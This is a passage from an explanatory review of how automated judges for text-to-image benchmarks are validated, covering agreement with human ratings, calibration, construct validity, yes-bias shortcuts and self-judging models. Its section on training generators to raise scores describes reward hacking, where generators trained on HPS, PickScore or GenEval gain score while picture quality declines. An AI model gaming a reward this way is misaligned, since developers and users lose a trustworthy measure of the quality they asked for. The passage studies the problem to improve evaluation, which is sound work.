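A benchmark can also get the overall level right while misjudging individual pictures, as judge B did in the invented example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, using pictures of countable things such as chairs, traffic lights and drawers. One of the researchers labeled every picture, and others checked samples. The main comparison used 2,280 pictures from two generators, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev.

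Two judge models gave pass rates 2.85 and 1.05 percentage points below the human rate, but they differed widely in how well they agreed with humans on individual pictures. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.277 for the first model and 0.764 for the second. An object detector's pass rate was only 4.63 points too high overall, but it was 17.5 points too low for phones, 10.8 too low for chairs and 42.2 too high for traffic lights. Its kappa was 0.016, so its agreement with humans was barely better than chance.

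When errors cancel out, an average can also hide mistakes in comparing generators. People scored Qwen-Image-2512 25.4 points above FLUX.2-dev, and all 20 combinations of judge model and instructions gave a smaller difference. The judge with the error of -2.85 gave a difference of 0.4 points. It scored Qwen-Image-2512 too low and FLUX.2-dev too high, so its average across the two looked accurate.

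In a further test, people rated a third generator, Z-Image, 4.7 points above FLUX.2-dev, but one judge model rated it below FLUX.2-dev under all four sets of instructions. The judge scored Z-Image accurately but overrated FLUX.2-dev by 5 to 11 points. Li and colleagues caution that the human ranking could change with other prompts and does change if the traffic lights are left out. They recommend reporting how much a judge distorts each comparison the benchmark is supposed to settle, and treating the comparison as unresolved if the uncertainty is too large.

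### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues responded to GenEval's problems with a new benchmark, GenEval 2, and a new scoring method, Soft-TIFA. Each of the benchmark's 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms", which are single objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms. Like TIFA, Soft-TIFA uses one question per atom, but its questions come from templates, so they cover the whole prompt. Like VQAScore, it uses the probability that a question-answering model assigns to the correct answer, rather than marking each answer right or wrong.

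The method combines these probabilities in two ways. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole picture is correct, since a single low value pulls it down. If three atoms have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43.

Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with people by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 50 percent. The geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5 percent, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. All three used the same question-answering model, Qwen3-VL.

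Prompt difficulty accounts for part of that figure. Gemini succeeded on 58 percent of the prompts with three atoms and 4 percent of those with ten. Scoring each of Gemini's pictures only by the number of atoms in its prompt would give an AUROC of about 75 percent.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so, like a rank correlation, it can't show whether they are too high or too low overall. The table compares the geometric version's scores with the percentage of pictures in which people found every atom correct, using the original prompts.

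| Generator | Soft-TIFA | Human | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | +2.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 9.1 | 4.3 | +4.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 21.3 | 14.0 | +7.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 22.8 | 14.3 | +8.5 |
| Flux.1-dev | 21.1 | 15.3 | +5.8 |
| Bagel | 23.1 | 16.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 33.8 | 26.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 | 31.0 | +13.6 |

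Pearson r between the two columns is 0.99, but every score is too high, by 7.1 points on average. The geometric mean probably causes much of this. People give a picture with one wrong atom a 0, but the one in the example above scores 0.43. Soft-TIFA is useful for ranking these generators, but its 44.6 for Gemini does not mean 44.6 percent of the pictures are correct. The arithmetic version comes closer to its own target, the share of correct atoms, with errors below two points for all but the two oldest generators.

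To test resistance to drift, the researchers ran VQAScore and Soft-TIFA with three generations of the Qwen question-answering model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. VQAScore did well on image generators older than its Qwen model and progressively worse on newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less. With the oldest Qwen model instead of the newest, Soft-TIFA's overall AUROC fell from 94.5 to 93.0 percent, while VQAScore's fell from 92.4 to 87.0. The researchers suggest this may be because short questions about single atoms are easier to answer on unfamiliar pictures.

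The experiment could not test the recommended setup in the same way, because all eight generators came out before Qwen3-VL. Kamath and colleagues accept that Soft-TIFA may drift over a longer period, and call for continual audits. At release, it already scored verbs such as "chasing" too low. People judged 65.0 percent of these atoms correct in pictures from Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, but Soft-TIFA's score for them was 31.4. The score would therefore understate the progress of a generator that improved mainly at actions.

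Between human audits, users can watch for some problems by comparing two judge models. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, reports Soft-TIFA from the official Qwen judge alongside the result from a second model, InternVL3.5, which answers the same questions. A growing gap between the two results would be a warning. Both models may make the same mistake, so this check can't replace new human ratings.

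### The right order at the wrong level

The largest study of this problem, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), concerns text. It compared scores from 33 configurations of automated judges with ratings from people with experience in the relevant occupation. These people rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. In the paper's example, a paralegal rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an automated judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the paralegal accepts three summaries and the automated judge accepts none.

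The workers accepted 61.1 percent of 4,501 real answers, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent. How well a judge ordered the answers was a poor guide to how high its scores were. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned Qwen model each ordered about 60 percent of pairs correctly, counting ties as half, yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart. The judge with the smallest mean error, 0.12 points, still accepted 78.4 percent of the answers because its scores clustered near the threshold. A mean error close to zero is therefore not enough if the benchmark reports a pass rate.

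The judges' scores followed human ratings somewhat less closely than this section's title suggests. The best judge ordered 65.8 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3 percent for a simple program based on word frequencies. Each answer also had only one human rating, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in order came from the judges' errors. Random noise in the human ratings can't explain the differences in overall level, since it would raise some ratings and lower others.

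Calibration, which converts a judge's scores using a set of human ratings, removed nearly all of the mean error. It made the judges little more informative, as the corrected scores explained at most 8.5 percent of the variance in individual ratings. Acceptance rates based on applying the threshold of 7 to the corrected scores were still typically wrong by 10.7 points. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the acceptance rate directly, the error almost vanished, but a constant that did not use the judge's scores did equally well. Researchers should therefore calibrate the number that the benchmark will publish and compare the result with such a constant.

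### Reporting error next to correlation

Some image benchmarks already report both rank correlation and absolute error against human ratings. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether generators will make pictures that help someone cause harm, such as forged records. Three AI judges score each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the prompt, how fully it realises the harmful request and how usable it would be, and the benchmark averages their scores. Three people rated 300 of the pictures using the same definitions. Across the three measures, Spearman ρ between the AI and human scores was 0.89 to 0.94, and the mean absolute error was 0.20 to 0.35 points, or 5 to 9 percent of the scale's range.

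These errors are small, especially given how noisy the panel means are. If single ratings typically missed the true average by one point, even a perfect judge would have a mean absolute error of about 0.46 against the average of three. The raters must have been more consistent than that for the errors to be this small. The correlations are harder to generalise because Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that covered the whole range of scores. They point out that the correlations need not hold for the benchmark's natural mix, in which many pictures score near the top.

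A signed mean error for each generator would make the validation more useful. The three highest average usability scores are 4.20, 4.18 and 4.14. Errors of 0.35 on single pictures could cancel out over hundreds of pictures and preserve that order, or they could all be in the same direction for one generator and change the ranking, yet the mean absolute error would be the same in both cases.

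## Whether the score measures what its name says

Benchmark scores are named after properties such as "faithfulness", "alignment" and "photorealism". Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is meant to measure. A score can track human ratings, and even match their level, while depending mostly on some other property that raters also reward.

Researchers can't check a test for anxiety against a more accurate instrument, as they can with a ruler, because none exists. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing measures of such traits through a network of predictions about how their scores should behave. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, where many benchmarks are presented as measures of abstract abilities such as mathematical reasoning.

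In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added two checks that are easy to apply to image scores. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between different methods of measuring the same property. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between measures of different properties. Suppose a judge model's "match" score correlates at 0.60 with people's match ratings, which looks like decent convergent evidence. The score still fails the discriminant check if it correlates at 0.65 with people's beauty ratings and at 0.80 with the judge's own "beauty" score. In that case, both of the judge's scores seem to reflect a single overall rating of each picture.

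Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this framework to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They also included the consequences of using a measure, which matter when developers train generators to raise a score. Another part of the framework is content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as covering the full scope of a property instead of only the part that is easy to measure. For example, a perfect correlation with human ratings on GenEval's template prompts would not support a claim about prompt following in general.

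A later framework by Wallach and colleagues, summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), distinguishes a loose background concept, its precise definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. For prompt following, the definition might be that every object, attribute and relation in the prompt appears in the picture. The instrument might be a list of questions and a model that answers them. A panel answering "How well does the image match the description?" is a second instrument for the same concept, and it can also mismeasure the property, because raters may overlook a wrong count or forgive it in an attractive picture.

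Few benchmark developers fully examine whether a score measures what its name says. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half of the articles presenting them discussed validity, and nearly all the articles had a weakness in at least one area.

### When prompt length produces the correlation

This invented example uses eight pictures made from prompts of 5 to 20 words, and the automated score is out of ten. The last two columns show how far each value lies from the straight line that best predicts it from the number of words.

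| Picture | Words | Score | Panel mean | Score minus line | Panel mean minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 4 | -1 | -0.5 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | -0.5 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 4 | -1 | 0.5 |
| E | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F | 15 | 4 | 2 | -1 | -0.5 |
| G | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 | -0.5 |
| H | 20 | 2 | 2 | -1 | 0.5 |

Pearson r between the scores and the panel means is 0.83, about the same as UmniBench's. But both columns also correlate with the number of words at -0.91. The partial correlation is the correlation between the last two columns, and there is a shortcut for it:

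r(xy, z removed) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Here x is the score, y is the panel mean and z is the number of words in the prompt. The numerator is 0.833 − (−0.913)², which is 0, so among pictures with equally long prompts, the judge model's scores have no overall relation to the panel's ratings. A program that ignored the pictures and gave shorter prompts higher scores would correlate with the panel means at 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the judge model.

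The low ratings may be fair, since long prompts ask for more and generators probably get more of them wrong. But the 0.83 isn't evidence that the judge model can recognise a bad picture. That matters a great deal for a leaderboard, where every generator gets the same prompts, so prompt length can't distinguish one generator from another.

Partial correlation removes only the linear effects of measured variables. If word count is a rough stand-in for difficulty, some of the effect of difficulty remains. Range restriction can also make a good judge model look poor, because pictures from equally long prompts may differ little in quality.

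Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found a real case where picture quality plays the role of prompt length. They trained small predictors on top of six existing vision networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, meaning how natural rather than AI-made the pictures look. Twenty-five people had rated the 1,367 pictures for both authenticity and quality. The table shows four of the networks.

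| Network | r with rated authenticity | r with rated quality | r with authenticity, quality removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

VGG16's "authenticity" predictions correlate more strongly with quality ratings than with authenticity ratings, and their correlation with authenticity disappears after controlling for quality. EfficientNetB3 has the lowest ordinary correlation with authenticity of the four models and DenseNet161 has the highest, but after controlling for quality, EfficientNetB3's correlation is higher than DenseNet161's. Anyone choosing a metric by its ordinary correlation would therefore have chosen a worse measure of what is specific to authenticity.

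The human ratings of authenticity and quality are also hard to separate, with a correlation of 0.84. Given the reliabilities that Re Depaolini and Hasson report, 0.67 and 0.76, two ratings with unrelated errors should correlate at no more than about √(0.67 × 0.76), or 0.71. The errors are therefore probably related, perhaps because people who disliked a picture marked it down on both scales. There may be little reliable information about authenticity alone for any network to predict.

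### Four metrics that people had already validated

In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) examined CLIPScore, TIFA, VPEval and DSG, whose developers had defended them by citing their correlation with human judgments. (VPEval has a language model write a short program that calls an object detector, a text reader or a question-answering model.) The study tested whether each metric gives an interpretable result, responds to the text, responds to the image and resists known shortcuts. None met all four requirements. CLIPScore failed on interpretability because it gives only a single number, the other three failed to resist shortcuts, and all four had mixed results on responding to the image.

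The prompts came from COCO, a collection of captions for everyday photographs, and Winoground, whose paired captions use the same words in a different order. The researchers scored real photographs and pictures from four generators. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations across these five sources on COCO. Concreteness and imageability are published ratings of how easily people can sense or picture what a word refers to, averaged over the words in each prompt.

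| Metric | Prompt length | Concreteness | Imageability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | -0.10 to 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.08 | -0.06 to 0.12 |
| TIFA | -0.74 to -0.45 | -0.05 to -0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| VPEval | -0.86 to -0.69 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| DSG | -0.94 to -0.74 | -0.05 to -0.01 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

On Winoground, DSG was the only metric whose correlation with length was negative for all five sources, ranging from -0.80 to -0.36. Ross and colleagues conclude that the metrics depend much more on language than on vision.

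The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Concreteness and imageability describe the words of the prompt, so a metric could use every pixel of the picture and still not correlate with them. The columns also may not be comparable. The researchers mark a correlation of 0.29 between CLIPScore and length as not significant, but one of 0.03 with concreteness as significant. With 11,525 pictures per generator, 0.29 would be highly significant, so the length correlations were probably calculated from averages over groups of pictures. Such averaging can turn a modest correlation into one of -0.94.

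The same caution applies to the number of questions, which correlates with the three question-based scores at -0.92 to -0.97 on COCO. Ross and colleagues suggest that more questions give the model more chances to make a mistake. But TIFA's score is the share of correct answers, so more questions would go with a lower score only if the extra questions are harder than the others or the pictures are worse.

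A program could score highly on TIFA and DSG without looking at the image. For TIFA's yes/no questions on COCO, the expected answer was "yes" 99.7 percent of the time, and for DSG it was always "yes". In TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was correct 94 percent of the time. Question-answering models are known to favour "yes" and the first option. A program that always chose them would score about 97 percent on TIFA and 100 percent on DSG for any picture, while real photographs scored 83.0 and 79.2.

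Such a program would be useless for ranking pictures, since it would give every generator's picture for a prompt the same score. A yes-bias therefore mainly risks making the scores too high. It also weakens the ranking if bad pictures pass often enough to score about as well as good ones.

Ross and colleagues also replaced the question-answering model with a language model that never saw the picture, and the scores were only slightly lower. When they kept the question-answering model but gave it a random picture from the dataset, the scores fell sharply. So the question-answering model does use the picture, but we can learn very little from its average score about how well it does so.

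All these results depend on the judge models of the time. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters wrote the questions, and BLIP-2, released in 2023, answered them. TIFA, VPEval and DSG correlated moderately to strongly with one another, but using the same two models would by itself produce some agreement.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) is a partial retest with newer judges, on prompts that specify what a picture must not show, such as "a non-wooden bench". Three people labelled each of 600 pictures. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges and the majority human label, using one question per object and statement. In the plain wording, the question is whether the bench is wooden, and the right answer is "no"; in the negated wording, it is whether the bench is non-wooden.

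| Judge model | Plain wording | Negated wording |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG, used in TIFA | 0.160 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.697 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.695 | 0.526 |

The newer judges are far better, so the 2024 results may no longer fully hold. Yet changing the wording, with the same pictures and labels, still lowers their performance by 0.08 to 0.17. The experiment doesn't isolate yes-bias, because the wording and the right answer change together. Prompts with negation are also unusually hard, and mPLUG would probably do better on ordinary ones.

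### A model that judges its own pictures

In *UmniBench*, models answer questions about their own pictures. The developers present this as a way to test understanding, generation and editing together without an outside judge. But a wrong answer can mean either that the picture is wrong or that the model misread a correct picture.

Suppose each question has two possible answers. Model A's pictures are right for 90 percent of the questions, but it misreads pictures 30 percent of the time. Model B's pictures are right for 70 percent, and it misreads 10 percent of the time. If a misreading turns a wrong picture into the expected answer, the scores are:

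A: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

B: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The scores are identical, although human raters would prefer A's pictures. A model might also misclassify its own pictures in a way that raises its score. If it has learned the wrong texture for brushed steel, it may draw that texture and then label it as brushed steel.

*UmniBench* contains evidence that a model's ability to read pictures strongly affects the score. In its separate test of understanding, GPT-4o makes the first picture in each case and other models answer the questions. The first-stage score is 86.83 percent when Kimi-VL-A3B answers and 40.51 percent when the older BLIP-VQA does. In the main test, where GPT-4o answers questions about its own first pictures, it scores 83.29 percent. GPT-4o made the first pictures each time, so nearly all of the 46-point range must come from differences in the answers.

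The volunteers in the user study rated how well the pictures matched the prompts and did not rate any answers. The correlation of 0.828 therefore supports the score as a measure of that match but does not test the claim about understanding. If the points in the plot came from several models, the correlation could also be high because models that draw well tend to read pictures well. If they came from one model, the plot would not show differences between models in reading ability.

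The benchmark allows the use of outside models, which helps separate the two abilities but introduces the outside judge's errors. A better check would be to have people answer the benchmark's nine questions per case on a sample of pictures. Their answers would show how often the pictures are right, and the model's answers on the right pictures would show how often it misreads them.

### Agreement between two judge models

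Some developers compare two automated judges while they wait for human ratings. Chen (2026) did this in *Can AI Draw Science?* for SciDraw-Bench, a benchmark of scientific figures. The benchmark shares its name with the top-scoring product, SciDraw AI. GPT-4o and Gemini scored the figures for semantic correctness, structure and drawing conventions. The Pearson correlation between the two judges was 0.58 to 0.63 over 46 pairs of scores. Chen calls the scores internally consistent estimates that still need the human study, which is ongoing.

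Two automated judges can agree because they share a bias. If 60 percent of the variance in each judge's scores came from a shared bias toward tidy, colourful diagrams, and the rest were unrelated noise, their scores would correlate at 0.6 even if neither could tell a correct figure from a wrong one. Their correlation with expert ratings of correctness could be 0. A human panel can share a bias too, but a claim that a score stands in for human judgment should be tested against human ratings.

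A low correlation between two judges is more informative than a high one, which proves very little about either judge. If two judges correlate at 0.6, they cannot both correlate above √[(1 + 0.6)/2], or 0.89, with any third measure, so at least one of them is limited.

### Training a generator to raise its score

A validation study samples pictures from generators that were not trained to get a high score. Once developers train a generator for that purpose, they select for pictures that the judge model rates highly, including those it overrates.

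Even picking the highest-scoring picture from a set selects for error as well as quality. Suppose a score is the sum of a picture's quality and an unrelated error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score correlates with quality at 0.71. The highest-scoring of 1,000 pictures will score about 4.6 points above average, but on average half of that is quality and half is error. The selected picture is still better than average. Training a generator to raise the score can do worse, because it changes the generator and can produce kinds of pictures that the validation study never contained. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the property it stands for declines.

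Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several scores. Training on the preference metric HPS raised HPS but made the pictures garish and lowered scores for getting the requested objects and relations right. Training on an object detector's score produced simple scenes centred on the objects and lowered the preference scores. Distortions such as duplicated limbs appeared under every score they tried. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports a similar result for GenEval. Training raised a generator's GenEval score to 0.94, while the average of three other quality scores fell to 84 percent of the original model's.

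These comparisons are between automated scores, which sometimes differ on whether the pictures got worse. On WISE, a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, HPS training raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452 for the smaller Janus-Pro model but lowered it from 0.547 to 0.475 for the larger one.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with a standard method, once on the preference metric PickScore and once on how accurately a program could read the text in the pictures. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, and text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert evaluators then compared pictures from before and after training in pairs, using 100 prompts in each setting. They judged the PickScore-trained generator worse than the original on image quality, and the text-trained one worse on both quality and aesthetics. Pairwise choices show the direction of a change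 but not its size in rating points.

The text score may still be a good measure of legible text, which did improve. The PickScore result gives more reason to doubt that the score measures human preference, because image quality is a large part of what people prefer.

Mao and colleagues also trained generators with their own method, which updates the preference model during training and adds reference pictures to the text reward. These reached almost the same scores, 22.78 and 0.91, but evaluators preferred them to the conventionally trained generators in 70 percent of the quality comparisons for PickScore and 85.3 percent of the aesthetic comparisons for text. The researchers were promoting their own method, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison. Still, such a wide gap between generators with nearly equal scores strongly suggests that neither score measures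 overall quality.

### Tests that go further than correlation

Controlled edits test how the judge model responds to one property at a time. A researcher takes a picture of a red cup for the prompt "a red cup", changes only the cup to blue, and checks that the score falls. The researcher then changes something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the wall, and checks that the score stays the same. Editing software can leave traces, so the second edit also shows whether the score changes simply because the picture was edited.

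Hong and colleagues ran a related test on 202 pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had distortions. HPS scored the undistorted picture higher in 108 pairs, which is no better than guessing. ImageReward did so in 133 pairs, and a widely used aesthetic predictor in only 84. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. These failures could easily go unnoticed in a correlation computed on ordinary pictures if few of them had distortions.

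In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) automatically built more than a million contrasting prompt-image pairs. Many metrics failed on negation, and every open-source metric they tested failed at least 24 percent of the cases that required identifying body parts. Some automatically built pairs will not show the intended contrast, so people should inspect a sample.

Discriminant checks need very little extra work. If raters score both match and beauty, developers can report the judge's correlation with each, and the partial correlation with each after controlling for the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant checks to 56 existing AI benchmarks, so the checks are also practical after a benchmark's release.

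A judge model should also predict the human ratings better than simple baselines do, such as word count, the number of questions or a language model that never sees the picture. Another useful test is to give the judge the wrong picture for each prompt, which should make its scores drop sharply.

The hardest test uses generators that had no part in developing the metric. Developers can fix all the metric's settings using older generators, then collect fresh ratings for newer ones, which also gives early warning of benchmark drift. At least one test generator should be trained to raise the score, with ratings of its images from before and after training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) partly does this by training on a text-reading score and testing with other automated scores kept out of training. Its human check is weak, though, because a single annotator, one of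 the researchers, made each comparison on only 30 prompts.

### When a narrow proxy is enough

Few scores would pass all these tests, but a developer may fairly reply that many decisions don't require a score that does. Someone choosing between two scores to train a model with needs to know which one leads to better pictures, whatever the scores measure.

*HPSv3++* (2026) compares two copies of the generator Qwen-Image trained in the same way, one on the older preference score HPSv3 and one on the paper's new version. Twelve people judged the results on 100 prompts and preferred pictures from the copy trained on the new score 77.5 percent of the time. That is a good reason to choose the new score for this generator and training method, even without a theory of what "human preference" is. The comparison doesn't show that either copy is better than the original generator, or that the score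 would rank other companies' generators fairly.

The reply therefore works for a stated decision that someone has tested, and becomes weaker as the name on the leaderboard gets broader. Elfatairy and colleagues say that their score measures whether a forbidden property is absent, not whether the model understood the negation. In their benchmark, the old generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 satisfies a single negated requirement 44.1 percent of the time and a single positive one only 36.1 percent. This is not good evidence that the model understands "not red" better than "red", because a weak generator often leaves out a forbidden colour by accident.
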